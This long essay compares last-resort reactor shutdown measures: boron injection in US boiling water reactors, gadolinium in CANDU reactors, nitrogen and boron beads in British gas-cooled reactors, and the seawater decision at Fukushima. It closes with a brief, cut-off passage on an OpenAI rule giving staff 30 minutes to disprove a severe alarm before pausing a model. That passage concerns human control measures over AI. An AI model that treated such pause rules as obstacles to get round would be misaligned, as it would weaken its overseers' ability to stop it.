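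The staff used the same $5.0 million for new plants in general, which favored automation because a plant without the equipment in its design would also have to buy and maintain it. Elsewhere in the paper, the staff put the total cost for a new plant at $16.0 million, of which automation accounts for about $12.5 million. With that figure, the ratio falls from 0.56 to about 0.22. The accidental injection would still be the largest single cost.

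The next table shows how the benefit-to-cost ratio changes under other assumptions. The first row gives the staff's results, and each other row changes one input.

| Assumption | Existing plant | Equipment already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's figures | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Accidental injection costs two days | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| No accidental injection | 0.16 | No cost counted |
| Mechanical scram failures three times as frequent | 0.38 | 1.7 |
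| Crews never start boron in time | 0.54 | 2.4 |

The fourth row comes from an appendix to the staff's paper, which uses past failures to estimate that mechanical failures occur in three of every 100,000 scrams at General Electric's boiling water reactors. The main calculation used one in 100,000. But the only mechanical failure on record was at Browns Ferry 3, and a single event is weak evidence for either number. The utilities thought the staff's overall failure rate was five to ten times too high. If so, automation would have been worth about half a million dollars or less.

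The benefit also depends on how often a reactor needs a scram. Automatic scrams at US plants fell to about an eighth of their 1983 rate by the late 1990s. If the other inputs had stayed the same, the benefit of automation would have shrunk in proportion, to roughly $350,000.

In all these cases, the ratio for existing plants stays below 1, even if operators are certain to fail. For plants that already have the equipment, almost any change in favour of automation reverses the result.

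### Why the staff recommended automation anyway

A ratio of 0.56 means automation cost nearly twice what it was worth. According to Minogue, the staff used such ratios only as an aid and relied more on engineering judgement when a result was close. The staff argued that boiling water reactors were especially vulnerable to a failed scram. The oldest of the three containment designs might fail before the core melted, leaving little to hold back the radioactivity.

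The task force had also set a goal of no more than about one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years from failed scrams. The manual design narrowly missed this goal, at 1.2 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, and the automatic one met it easily. The staff did not make the goal a requirement because they expected it to be costly for some plants to meet.

Their other argument was that engineers could make accidental injections rare. The draft guidance called for as few accidental actuations as possible. For the separate scram circuits, it allowed logic that required two signals to agree before triggering a scram. Such logic prevents one faulty signal from triggering the system, but it also lets one dead signal stop the system from working when the plant needs it.

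The recommendation was also cheap for the industry as a whole. Most new plant designs already included automatic injection, and the staff expected the requirement to affect only a few plants under construction. They estimated that all the proposed changes would cost about $525 million for 131 reactors, or roughly 0.1 percent of the revenue those reactors would earn over 30 years.

The NRC published the final rule in June 1984 and kept the staff's division between existing and new plants. A plant counts as new if it received its construction permit after July 26, 1984.

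The NRC's published text of the rule lists four later amendments, the last in 2007, and still includes the division. The 1983 draft guidance would have required separate sensors for the backup scram circuits, which the current rule does not. The staff also proposed a second scram system for Westinghouse reactors such as Salem, but the current text requires one only at reactors from two other manufacturers.

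### Would a crew hold back?

The staff's error rates depended only on how much time a crew had, with no separate allowance for a crew that knew what to do but put it off because of the clean-up. Krois, Haas and colleagues (1985) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory looked more closely at what crews would have to do. Their *Human Factors Review for Severe Accident Sequence Analysis* examined a failed scram at Browns Ferry 1 in which the main steam valves had also closed.

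The researchers used a full-scale simulator of the plant's control room, with two experienced instructors acting as the operators. They videotaped the sessions, recorded every switch movement and broke the crew's work into individual steps. They judged six actions critical. One was checking the conditions for boron injection and starting it. The others were inserting rods by hand, cooling the suppression pool, opening relief valves, lowering the water level and, if necessary, depressurising the reactor.

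The researchers estimated the chance of human error for four of these actions by combining published error rates for the individual steps and adjusting them for stress. The estimate was 3.7% for boron, with a range from 1.5% to 26%, about 13% for cooling the pool, and about 18% for inserting rods, although the researchers expected operators to notice and correct most errors with the rods. The Oak Ridge estimate for boron is close to the NRC staff's 5% for a crew with 17 minutes, but it covers mistakes in carrying out the procedure, while the staff's figure is the chance of missing a deadline.

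The researchers also ran a computer model of a control room crew 1,000 times. The simulated crews took an average of 33.4 minutes to finish all their safety-related actions, and their times ranged from 23.0 to 43.8 minutes. A separate analysis had found that the containment would fail after 36.8 minutes if nobody acted. *Human Factors Review for Nuclear Power Plant Severe Accident Sequence Analysis* (Krois and Haas, 1985) places that time at about the 85th percentile of the simulated runs, so roughly 15% of the crews finished later.

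That does not mean that 15% of crews would lose the containment, because the 36.8-minute figure is based on operators taking no action at all. A real crew's early steps would slow the accident and leave more time for the rest. But the average doesn't prove safety either, because it covers the whole list of tasks and doesn't show how early the crew started the boron.

Krois and colleagues describe boron injection as controversial because of the lengthy clean-up, and they think a crew might try every other remedy first, but they cite no observed case of such hesitation. One manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owned Browns Ferry, informally estimated that removing boron deposits from inside the reactor vessel would cost about $100 million, 20 times what the NRC staff allowed for an accidental injection. A crew that believed the higher figure would have a much stronger reason to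 wait, whether or not it was correct.

In discussing the boron decision, however, the researchers describe no crew that delayed, either at a plant or in the simulator. The simulator was also a poor test of reluctance, because the operators were instructors who practised the same kind of accident repeatedly, and a simulated injection left no boron to clean up.

Reluctance to inject boron would be hard to recognise even in a real emergency, because a crew has good reasons to try the rods first. The procedures told operators to look for trapped water in the rod drives and to remove fuses in case an electrical fault was holding the rods out. If either step worked, the plant would not need boron. Inserting the rods one at a time was much slower, at about a minute each, or about three hours for all 185. The control lever sprang back when released, so the operator had to stay within reach of it,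 and in the simulator the same operator was responsible for the boron. A late injection could therefore result from a heavy workload or from following the procedure, as well as from worry about the cost.

New emergency procedures, which the owners of boiling water reactors had drawn up together, left operators less choice about injecting boron. Injection became mandatory if at least five neighbouring rods, or 30 anywhere in the core, were more than 18 inches from full insertion, and either the crew could not maintain the water level or the suppression pool reached 110°F (43°C). If no senior member of the shift was available to give the order, the operator at the controls could start the injection without it.

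At the NRC staff's warming rate of 3.75°F a minute, a pool that began at 90°F would reach the limit in a little over five minutes, leaving the crew about 12 of its 17 minutes. A fixed limit is a compromise between automating the injection and leaving the decision entirely to the crew. A person can still stop a false alarm from putting boron into a healthy reactor, but no longer has to decide during the emergency whether the clean-up is worth it. Krois and colleagues still wanted managers to reinforce the need for prompt action, and recommended training that showed crews what could happen to the containment if they waited.

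The NRC staff had counted the restart penalty only as a cost of false alarms, which weighed against automation. If the penalty also makes crews wait, it is a reason to automate too. At plants with the equipment in place, the benefit of automation would have matched its $5.0 million cost if crews' reluctance had raised the frequency of unacceptable failures from 1.2 to about 1.9 per 100,000 reactor-years. The Oak Ridge researchers' expectation makes some increase plausible, but they had no data to estimate its size.

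## Canadian and British reactors: absorbers as an equal system and as a last resort

Boiling water reactors use boron only as a last resort, whereas Canada's CANDU reactors have a system, equal in rank to the control rods, that automatically injects a liquid neutron absorber within seconds. British gas-cooled reactors use a neutron-absorbing gas as a backup to the rods, and some designs add a solid absorber as a backup to the gas. The choice depends mostly on how long the crew can wait and how hard the absorber is to remove.

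### Two fast systems in a CANDU reactor

Every reactor of this kind has a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split uranium-235 more readily. In a CANDU, the moderator is heavy water in a large tank called the calandria. The fuel sits in tubes that cross the tank, and a separate supply of hot, pressurised heavy water flows through them to carry away heat. According to *C6 Technical Summary*, an overview of the CANDU 6 model, the moderator stays cool and at low pressure. An absorber can therefore be injected into it without overcoming the coolant's pressure. In a pressurised water reactor, coolant pressure can keep boron out after a failed scram.

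Shutdown system 1 drops absorber rods into the moderator. Shutdown system 2 uses compressed helium to inject a gadolinium nitrate solution into the moderator through nozzles. Each delivers most of its effect within about two seconds. They must be this fast because a CANDU becomes more reactive when its coolant boils or leaks away, whereas extra steam makes a boiling water reactor less reactive. A ten-minute boron injection would be too slow, as would waiting for an operator to consider the clean-up.

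The Canadian rules on independence go further than the American ones for alternate rod injection, which allow the backup circuit to use the same sensors and require it to move the same rods. According to *CANDU Safety* (2001), a set of lecture slides in nuceng.ca's online library of Canadian nuclear engineering texts, each shutdown system must be effective for all accidents. The two systems may not share sensing, logic or actuation devices with each other or with the system that controls the reactor's power. A different group programs the microprocessors in each system.

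Designers also have to assume that part of each system fails. Beremai's *CANDU Overview* gives the assumptions for an accident in which coolant leaks inside the core. The two most effective rods do not drop, nor do any that the accident has damaged, and the gadolinium system's most effective nozzle does not work. Whatever remains must still shut the reactor down. The operator may not run the reactor at power if either system is known to be unavailable, even if the other works.

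Canadian regulators have long required each shutdown system to be unavailable no more than a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. If this is also the chance that a system fails when needed, two fully independent systems would fail together once in a million demands. But if a tenth of each system's failures had a shared cause, the pair would fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. A small overlap matters more when each system is more reliable. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's current rules, *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities, Version 2* (2023), let an applicant meet the intent of a requirement by other means if evidence supports the alternative.

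The systems' triggers include high neutron power, a rapid rise in power, low coolant flow, abnormal coolant pressure, low water in the steam generators and high pressure in the reactor building. Each system measures these conditions with its own instruments, in three channels, and acts when two of the three agree, so a single failed instrument can neither cause a gadolinium injection nor prevent one.

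### Gadolinium comes out in hours, xenon takes longer

After an injection, the crew has to remove the gadolinium before the reactor can run again. Pumps send the moderator through an ion-exchange resin, which captures the gadolinium, and return the cleaned heavy water to the tank. A boiling water reactor, by contrast, would have to replace most of its borated water and treat it as waste.

*Starting Up a CANDU Reactor* (nuceng.ca, 2001) explains that removing the poison takes several hours because the equipment can extract it only at a limited rate. The procedure is for restarts after long outages, when the moderator may hold a different amount of gadolinium than after an emergency injection, but the same equipment limits the rate in both cases. As with diluting boron, the last traces take the longest to remove.

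Removing the gadolinium is part of starting the reactor, because k rises as its concentration falls. Before they begin, operators check that both shutdown systems are ready, measure the gadolinium concentration and ask the plant's technical staff to predict the power at each stage. They also request a small increase in power to see whether the control equipment responds correctly. They ask the shift supervisor for permission to start only after completing these steps.

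Xenon-135 usually causes the longer wait. At high power, neutrons destroy most of it soon after it forms, and a shutdown ends that destruction while iodine-135 is still producing more. Suppose that 95% of the xenon comes from iodine, and that neutrons remove 90% of it at full power while the rest decays. With the half-lives of 6.57 and 9.1 hours, the ratio of xenon at time t to xenon at shutdown is then:

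X(t)/X₀ = e^(−0.0762t) + 24.7 × (e^(−0.0762t) − e^(−0.1055t))

Here t is in hours. The first term is the decay of the xenon present at shutdown, and the second is the xenon that forms from iodine afterwards.

| Hours after shutdown | Xenon, relative to the level at shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 2.2 |
| 37.5 | 1.0 |

The inputs are round numbers for a reactor at high power, so the times are approximate. A CANDU is especially sensitive to the rise because it burns natural uranium or other fuel low in uranium-235 and has little spare reactivity. Operators can offset the first part of the rise by withdrawing adjuster rods, which normally sit in the core. This typically gives them about half an hour to restart. If they don't restart in that time, they must wait roughly a day and a half.

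How much the gadolinium delays a restart therefore depends on what else would have delayed the crew. If a false signal dropped only the rods and the crew identified it at once, the reactor could be running again within the half-hour. If the same signal triggered the gadolinium system, the reactor would be down for the full day and a half, because nobody can clean the moderator in time. But if the crew needed more than half an hour to investigate, the injection might add no delay, since staff could remove the gadolinium while the xenon decayed. Even a day and a half is far less than the ten days that NRC staff allowed for an accidental boron injection.

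### Gadolinium as hold-down, and what went wrong at Pickering

For long outages, Canadian operators put the plant into a "guaranteed shutdown state", in which no change in the core and no equipment failure could make the reactor critical. *The Use of Rod-Based Guaranteed Shutdown State in CANDU Reactors* (Serghiuta and Tholammakkil, 2015) describes the usual method, which is to add far more gadolinium to the moderator than the shutdown needs. The same neutron absorber that stops a CANDU in an emergency also keeps it shut down during routine maintenance.

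Staff then have to keep the gadolinium in the moderator. nuceng.ca's *Guaranteed Shutdown State* lists the precautions for a standard plant. Staff isolate the purification system so that it can't remove the gadolinium, and they isolate every point where heavy water could enter the tank. They also keep the moderator's pH below 6, because gadolinium nitrate can otherwise come out of solution.

The chemistry failed differently at Pickering, near Toronto. In April 2008, while unit 7 was in a guaranteed shutdown state, dissolved gadolinium began to disappear from the moderator. An earlier leak from a calandria tube had increased the carbon compounds in the water, and the gadolinium had combined with oxalate. The reactor stayed subcritical throughout, but the gadolinium concentration could have fallen below the guaranteed level if the operators had not intervened. They added more gadolinium and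 eventually drained the tank.

For a time the investigators didn't know where the missing gadolinium was, or whether the unit could restart. Staff had to remove solid deposits and develop new tools for the work. Sorin and Buchan record in *Pickering NGS Unit 7 Gadolinium Oxalate Formation Event* that the unit returned to service. Operators had added the poison expecting resin to remove it within hours, but contamination from an unrelated leak prevented that. A shutdown method designed to be recoverable can still turn out to be close to permanent when something else goes wrong.

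### Nitrogen behind the rods, and beads behind the nitrogen

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors use graphite bricks as the moderator and carbon dioxide as the coolant. Boron-containing control rods slide into vertical channels in the graphite. If too few go in, the secondary system replaces some of the carbon dioxide with nitrogen, which absorbs neutrons more strongly.

*Reactivity control*, part of the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, describes a version that works automatically in two steps. Nitrogen enters from beneath the core and first flushes the carbon dioxide out of 163 channels between the fuel channels. A second supply then fills all the channels in the core. The nitrogen can keep the reactor subcritical for several hours.

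A gas absorbs enough neutrons only if there is plenty of it, so the nitrogen has to stay at high pressure. *Improvements in or Relating to Nuclear Reactor Shut-Down Systems* (Walker, 1972), a patent from British Nuclear Design & Construction, points out that the pressure holds only if the reactor vessel remains intact. It adds that operators want to lower the pressure as soon as they can after an emergency, to reduce the chance of a radioactive leak, but venting the gas would also remove the absorber. If the rods were still stuck, the reaction could start again. Walker therefore proposed a third system whose only essential job was hold-down, although it could also serve as a fast second system in a reactor without nitrogen.

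Walker's absorber consists of small spheres of boron steel, boron-coated steel or boron-rich glass, stored in a hopper outside the pressure vessel. To use them, the crew releases compressed gas past the bottom of the hopper. The gas draws the spheres up a tube through the core and drops them into the top of an empty channel until the channel is nearly full. Once all these channels are full, the crew can safely vent the gas.

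The French account describes the same idea with a different delivery system. Carbon dioxide pushes beads 3 millimetres across into 32 channels from above. The nitrogen in this version is automatic, but an operator has to trigger the beads. They have to work after two other methods have failed or run out, and by then the nitrogen should have given the crew some hours to decide whether to use them.

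### Graphite cracks and flexible rods

The faults that most concerned British regulators changed as the reactors aged. Each core at Hunterston B, a two-reactor station in Scotland, contained about 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, held together by keys that fit into slots. Years of neutron bombardment shrink the graphite and create stresses that can crack a brick from top to bottom, starting at a slot. When a crack opens, the brick pushes its neighbours aside and may bend the channels that the control rods must enter.

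A distorted core is a common-cause failure, because every rod depends on a straight channel. An earthquake could worsen the distortion just when shutdown was most urgent. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator, considered shutdown during an earthquake a significant concern once this cracking had begun. It also reported that the operator had modified the plants in response.

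The new equipment at Hunterston included super-articulated control rods, which have more flexible joints. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), 12 of each reactor's 81 rods were of this type. These 12 could stop the chain reaction even if no other rod went in, and injected nitrogen would then keep the reactor shut down. EDF, the operator, supported this with computer models and tests in which a flexible rod entered a badly bowed channel with little delay.

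EDF's formal case for running the reactor rested on all 81 rods going in. It did not rely on the flexible rods or the nitrogen, which were extra protection in case that argument was wrong. An inspection of reactor 3 in March 2018 gave some reason to want that protection. It found more than 350 cracked bricks, EDF's operating limit, though fewer than the 700 EDF had shown to be tolerable. The forecast had been too low because it ignored cracks that one broken brick can cause in the next. The reactor stayed shut for over two years while EDF prepared a new case, in which it raised the tolerable number to 1,331 and forecast 781 cracked bricks after six more months of operation.

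The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Fault Studies Assessment of Hunterston B Power Station Reactor 3 Graphite Core* (2020) gives EDF's estimates of how reliable each backup was:

| Backup | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| Flexible rods alone, for shutdown and a few hours of hold-down | 2 in 10,000 |
| Nitrogen, for long-term hold-down | 1 in 100 |
| Nitrogen after an earthquake | 2.7 in 100 |
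| Nitrogen after planned improvements (target) | 1 in 1,000 |

After an earthquake that left only the flexible rods working, the combination would fail about 2.75 times in 100. Nearly all of that risk comes from the nitrogen, so keeping the reaction stopped was less reliable than stopping it. According to the regulator's assessment, EDF was considering injecting boron dust as additional protection for long-term hold-down.

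Adding a boron dust system that failed once in ten demands, for reasons unrelated to the nitrogen, would reduce the combined failure rate from 2.75 in 100 to about 0.3 in 100. The planned nitrogen improvements would reduce it to about 0.12 in 100 if they also held after an earthquake. On these rough figures, the nitrogen upgrade, which is recoverable, does better than a crude boron backup. However, it would still fail if the vessel could no longer hold pressure, whereas a solid absorber would stay in the core.

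EDF calculated that if the main rods failed no more than once in 1,000 demands, an earthquake of the severity it planned for, expected once in 10,000 years, would lead to a large release of radioactivity less than once in ten million years, even without counting the flexible rods or the nitrogen. EDF also considered running the reactor with a bigger shutdown margin, so that it could tolerate more stuck rods, but objected that this would cause operational difficulties.

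Using a different absorber does not by itself avoid the graphite problem. Rods, nitrogen and boron beads all need the core's vertical channels, according to *Inspection shutdowns in UK AGR nuclear power plants* in the trade magazine Operations Engineer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Review and Consideration of EC 371321/371221* (2024) confirms part of this for two newer stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, where distortion could open gaps between the bricks that form the secondary system's channels and so affect its performance.

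The 2024 review accepted that the gaps would be tolerable even with all 1,656 bricks in the central core cracked, and that the rods would go in during a once-in-10,000-years earthquake. EDF's results indicated that stronger earthquakes might impede some rods. The concern also remains at other stations, because EDF's *Two UK nuclear plants to generate for longer supporting energy security* (2025) announced that Heysham 1 and Hartlepool would operate until March 2028, an extension that followed a series of graphite inspections.

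### Would solid absorber have ended a reactor's life?

Walker expected that the reactor could run again. If engineers judged it safe, staff would open a cover at the bottom of each channel, by hand or by remote control, and let the spheres fall into a container. In an alternative layout, a second pipe returned them to the hopper. Walker considered it a major advantage that using the system would not leave the core "permanently useless", which suggests that engineers had reason to worry about absorbers that would.

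Earlier British inventors had made similar plans. *Improvements in or Relating to Means for Shutting Down Nuclear Reactors*, a patent from around 1960, describes boron-steel balls that magnets hold above the core in case the pressure vessel ruptures. Cutting the current to the magnets drops the balls into a tube. To reset the system, staff lift the tube with a grab and return the balls to their magazine. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority's *Means for Shutting Down Nuclear Reactors* describes much the same arrangement.

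But patents show what designers intended for a sound core, and beads could be much harder to recover from one that had cracked and shifted. EDF's six-month forecast for Hunterston included 22 bricks with a single crack more than 12 millimetres wide, four times the diameter of the beads in the French account. Beads that escaped into such gaps might stay there and keep absorbing neutrons.

Judging from the material alone, boron dust would probably be worse, because fine particles could settle throughout the graphite and the gas circuit. Neither the regulator's brief mention of the dust nor the patents for balls and beads shows whether a reactor could have restarted after using it, so the result may have been anything from a long clean-up to the permanent loss of the reactor.

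Kochka and Tobin (1985), in the American patent *Permanent deactivation of nuclear reactor*, proposed a deliberately permanent shutdown for a gas-cooled reactor. Boron compounds fed into the coolant would break down in the heat and coat the fuel's cooling channels with boron. The system was intended for emergencies in which water got into the reactor, and the coating was meant to form fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Kochka and Tobin gave up any prospect of restarting the reactor in exchange for an absorber that the coolant would carry to the fuel.

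### What a false alarm may cost

Canadian regulators accepted automatic gadolinium injection despite the restart penalty, perhaps because the average loss of production is small for a system that can act within seconds. If false signals triggered an injection once in ten years and each one stopped production for a day and a half, the plant would lose an average of 0.15 days of production a year.

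Now suppose that the injection ruined the reactor, and that the reactor had 20 years of operation left. To keep the average loss at 0.15 days a year, false alarms would have to be rarer than one in about 49,000 years:

(20 × 365) / 0.15 ≈ 49,000

Nobody could demonstrate such a rate from operating experience, so a permanent system almost has to wait for a human decision, unless the fault it guards against is both very fast and very likely.

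A permanent shutdown sacrifices less operating time as a plant ages. The Office for Nuclear Regulation agreed to restart Hunterston's reactor 3 in August 2020, and EDF later told it that the station would start removing its fuel by January 7, 2022, so the reactor had at most 16 months of operation left. With that little operating time at stake, the same calculation gives one false alarm in about 3,200 years.

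As with boron in a boiling water reactor, the penalty for using boron is also smaller in a real emergency. If the rods had jammed in a distorted core and the nitrogen was about to leak or be vented, the reactor would be unlikely to run again whatever the crew did, so ruining it with boron would cost its owner little. A crew with several hours of nitrogen left would have time to confirm that the emergency was real.

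## Fukushima Daiichi: the decision to inject seawater

In March 2011, staff at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had to decide whether to pump seawater into three boiling water reactors, knowing that it would probably ruin them. Emergency shutdowns had already stopped the chain reactions in all three, and the seawater was for removing decay heat. The accident is therefore evidence about how people decide to use a last resort, but has little bearing on how to stop a chain reaction.

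The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew that seawater could leave a reactor inoperable. Salt corrodes steel, and boiling seawater leaves deposits on hot fuel. Critics later accused the company of delaying the injection to save its reactors. TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater* answers the charge with a timeline for Unit 1, but judging the charge also requires looking at the other two reactors.

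### Fresh water first

An earthquake at 14:46 on March 11 cut off the plant's outside electricity. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami began to flood its generators, electrical panels and batteries. The crews lost most of their cooling equipment and many of their instruments, so they used fire engines to pump water into the reactors through the plant's fire protection pipes.

This worked only at low pressure. A fire engine could pump against about 1 megapascal (MPa), or ten times atmospheric pressure, but the pressure in Unit 3 reached about 7 MPa. So crews first had to let steam out through relief valves, which needed battery power to open.

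The times below come mainly from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a US study.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed cooling stopped | March 11, after the tsunami | March 14, 13:30 | March 13, 02:45 |
| Pressure low enough for fire engines | March 12, 02:45 | March 14, 19:00 | March 13, 09:00 |
| Fresh water started | March 12, 05:46 | – | March 13, 09:25 |
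| Fresh water ended | March 12, 14:53 | – | March 13, 12:20 |
| Seawater started | March 12, 19:04 | March 14, evening | March 13, 13:12 |

At about 17:12 on the first evening, site superintendent Masao Yoshida told staff to look into using fire engines at Unit 1. They began pumping fresh water from the nearest fire protection tank at 05:46 the next morning, or at around 04:00 according to a later TEPCO summary. Around noon, as the fresh water ran low, Yoshida ordered preparations to inject seawater, and TEPCO's president approved.

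At 14:54, when about 80,000 litres of fresh water had gone in, Yoshida ordered the switch to seawater. It was to come from a pit at Unit 3 that the tsunami had filled. At 15:36, just before the new line was ready, a hydrogen explosion in the Unit 1 building damaged the hoses. Staff had to evacuate, rescue the injured, measure radiation, clear radioactive debris and lay new hoses, so seawater injection did not begin until 19:04.

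Unit 3 kept some battery power, and its installed pumps ran until the operators shut down the last one early on March 13. They meant to open the relief valves and switch to a diesel fire pump, but the valves stayed shut and the installed pump would not restart. Workers spent about three hours collecting batteries from their own cars and connecting them. The pressure fell at about 09:00. The fresh water ran out at 12:20, and switching to seawater took 52 minutes. An explosion the next day destroyed the fire engine and hoses and stopped the flow for four and a half hours.

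Unit 2's steam-driven pump ran for almost three days, although nobody could control it. Fire engines were ready from the early morning of March 14, but the seawater pit had no room for another suction hose while it was supplying Unit 3. After the pump failed, headquarters pressed the plant to act sooner at this reactor, with TEPCO's president ordering Yoshida to lower its pressure without waiting to vent the containment.

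### The order to stop at Unit 1

The government gave conflicting signals about injecting seawater into Unit 1. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*, plant staff learned at 18:05 that the industry minister had legally ordered the injection. At 19:25, 21 minutes after pumping began, the company's liaison at the Prime Minister's office reported that the office had not yet approved it. Staff at headquarters and the plant conferred by video link and decided to suspend the injection.

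The liaison was Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO executive. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had demanded assurances from him and others that seawater would not cause recriticality, a restart of the chain reaction. Water acts as a moderator, which helps sustain a chain reaction, and the control rods in a badly damaged core may no longer be in place to stop it. TEPCO gives two reasons for agreeing to stop, neither of which was about saving the reactor. Takekuro feared that continuing without Kan's approval would damage cooperation with the government, and he expected the pause to be short because the company could show that recriticality would not happen.

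Yoshida pretended to comply. The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reports that he told workers in advance to ignore the instruction he was about to give, then ordered them to stop, and the seawater injection continued. This became known only after the government and TEPCO had issued a joint account on May 21. The press report *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt* says that Yoshida expected questions from the IAEA and wanted a factual report that other countries could learn from.

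The order therefore caused no delay, but only because one manager disobeyed it and hid this from his superiors. If he had obeyed, the length of the interruption would have depended on how quickly officials in Tokyo could resolve the Prime Minister's questions about the physics.

### Did TEPCO hold back to save its reactors?

TEPCO denies that it hesitated or intentionally delayed injecting seawater at Unit 1. It is an interested party, but much of its timeline supports the denial. The reactor received no water for four hours and 11 minutes between the end of freshwater injection and the start of seawater injection. All but 43 minutes of that gap came after the explosion, when the crew was repairing the damage.

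The morning's decisions are harder to judge. TEPCO says it had considered seawater from an early stage because the supply was unlimited, yet Yoshida ordered preparations only after fresh water had been flowing for about six hours. A manager who did not care about the reactor's future might have had the second line laid sooner. But the plant was short of people and equipment, and staff were also struggling to vent the containment. An earlier start could have avoided the 43-minute break, though the explosion might still have wrecked the hoses, as another explosion did at Unit 3 two days later.

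The clearest sign of reluctance to use seawater came at Unit 3. The government's investigation committee found that a TEPCO manager at the Prime Minister's office telephoned Yoshida early on March 13. The manager passed on the view that it was too soon for seawater, which would mean scrapping the reactor, and that the plant should use whatever fresh water it had. Yoshida then had the crew switch the line they were preparing from seawater to fresh water.

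The wish to save a reactor did influence a decision, but the resulting delay was probably short. Neither kind of water could enter until the pressure fell at about 09:00, and fresh water was flowing 25 minutes later. Another 52 minutes were lost in the midday change to seawater, which the crew might have avoided by using seawater from the start. Even if the preference for fresh water caused both delays, it held up cooling by little more than an hour and a quarter.

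Concern for equipment also influenced the earlier decision to shut down Unit 3's last installed pump. Its turbine was running below its normal speed range, and the operators feared damage. TEPCO argues that the pump was no longer delivering water, because its outlet pressure had fallen to that of the reactor, and that a broken turbine could have released radioactive steam into the building. If so, stopping the pump protected people as well as equipment. In the National Research Council's view, the operators' mistake was to stop the pump before they had a working replacement.

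The main investigations looked for the causes of the accident largely elsewhere:

- The government committee's interim report found the response inadequate and concluded that the risk of a tsunami had been underestimated for years, according to PBS's *Yotaro Hatamura*, an interview with its chairman.
- NAIIC, the parliamentary commission, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that could and should have been foreseen and prevented.
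- The IAEA concluded in 2011 that, without backup power, venting and seawater could not make up for the lost cooling.

The National Research Council names six factors that made the accident severe: loss of power, inadequate procedures and training, interference between neighbouring reactors, poor communication, confused responsibilities and too few staff. It does not name reluctance to lose the reactors as a factor.

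### How much the delay mattered

Any hesitation over injecting seawater at Unit 1 came too late to affect whether the core melted. Computer simulations that the National Research Council reviewed indicate that the water fell below the top of the fuel within three hours of the earthquake and below the bottom within five, leaving all the fuel uncovered before 20:00 on March 11. Yoshida ordered preparations for seawater injection 16 hours later.

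Unit 1 is also a poor test of whether people will sacrifice a working machine, because the reactor was already beyond recovery and seawater would destroy little of value. Staff could not see the core, but radiation had been rising since about 22:00 the previous evening. After the explosion, few can have expected the unit to run again.

Unit 1 lost much more time because everyone thought a cooling system was working when it wasn't. The system, an isolation condenser, turned steam from the reactor back into water, and a fail-safe circuit controlled its valves. When the circuit lost power, it signalled the valves to close, as if a pipe had burst. This fail-safe principle works well for control rods, but here it shut off the cooling. The control room operators took about three hours to realise that the cooling was off, and the plant's emergency centre took about eight. The operators also asked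 the centre for batteries to open the relief valves, but several hours passed before anyone acted on the request.

After the operators at Unit 3 stopped the last pump at 02:45, they had less than two hours to start injecting water to prevent core damage. The first fresh water arrived more than six hours after the pump stopped, when the core was probably already damaged. High pressure and flat batteries caused most of the delay. The government committee warned against a "hasty conclusion" that earlier action would have prevented the damage. It thought lowering the pressure much sooner, and then pumping smoothly with fire engines, might have slowed the damage and made later work easier.

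Starting the pumps did not guarantee cooling either. Only a fraction of the water appears to have reached the reactors at Units 1 and 3. In a June 2011 report, the Government of Japan describes a TEPCO analysis in which the flow was too low to keep melted fuel from damaging a reactor vessel. Once injection had begun, the amount of water reaching the fuel mattered more than whether it was fresh or salt.

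Unit 2 offered the best chance to act before the core was damaged, because its steam-driven pump gave the crew almost three days to prepare. Once the pump stopped, they had only a few hours to get water in. The relief valves were hard to open and keep open, attempts to vent the containment failed, and the pressure repeatedly rose too high for the fire engines to inject water. The explosion at Unit 3 had also halted work on the site that morning. The fuel had probably been uncovered for some time before water could enter. A firm decision to use seawater would not have been enough without low pressure and a clear path for the water.

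### Who may order such a step now

TEPCO's rules put the site superintendent, Yoshida, in charge of emergency measures and gave headquarters a supporting role, so on paper he already had the authority to inject seawater. In practice, TEPCO's president confirmed important decisions, a minister issued an order, and the Prime Minister's office expected to give its approval. NAIIC attributed some of the government's growing involvement to broken communications, which left officials feeling they were not getting accurate information in time.

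A review from the International House of Japan (2026) also found confusion over who was in charge of the response. Poor coordination between the plant and its outside support base delayed supplies, and staff could not operate some of the equipment that arrived.

TEPCO concluded that headquarters had been wrong to put an outsider's opinion above the superintendent's judgement. It wanted headquarters to provide people, materials and technical analysis, and to deal with outside bodies without interfering in the work on site. The company also told the National Research Council that it would assign staff to individual reactors and keep people on standby around the clock to restore power or inject cooling water.

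Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority adopted a similar division of responsibility. Homma, of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, explains that the authority's emergency guide makes the operator responsible for measures on site and governments responsible for protecting people outside. Under a 2012 amendment to Japan's nuclear emergency law, the Prime Minister can no longer give instructions on the regulator's technical judgements about keeping a nuclear plant safe.

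These changes make it less likely that a politician will interrupt a measure the plant has already started. They do less about an owner who is reluctant to start it, because the company that would lose the reactor still makes the first decision. A rule written in advance could help, like the one that requires US crews to inject boron when the suppression pool reaches a set temperature. NEA (2014), a report on managing accidents from the OECD's nuclear agency, includes guidance on "extreme measures". For seawater, a useful rule would have to limit how long a crew may look for fresh water and require it to prepare the seawater line in the meantime.

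## Withdrawing an AI model that can be restored

OpenAI now has the kind of time limit that might have helped at Fukushima. In August 2026 it announced that staff who receive a severe alarm about one of its models have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity that caused it.

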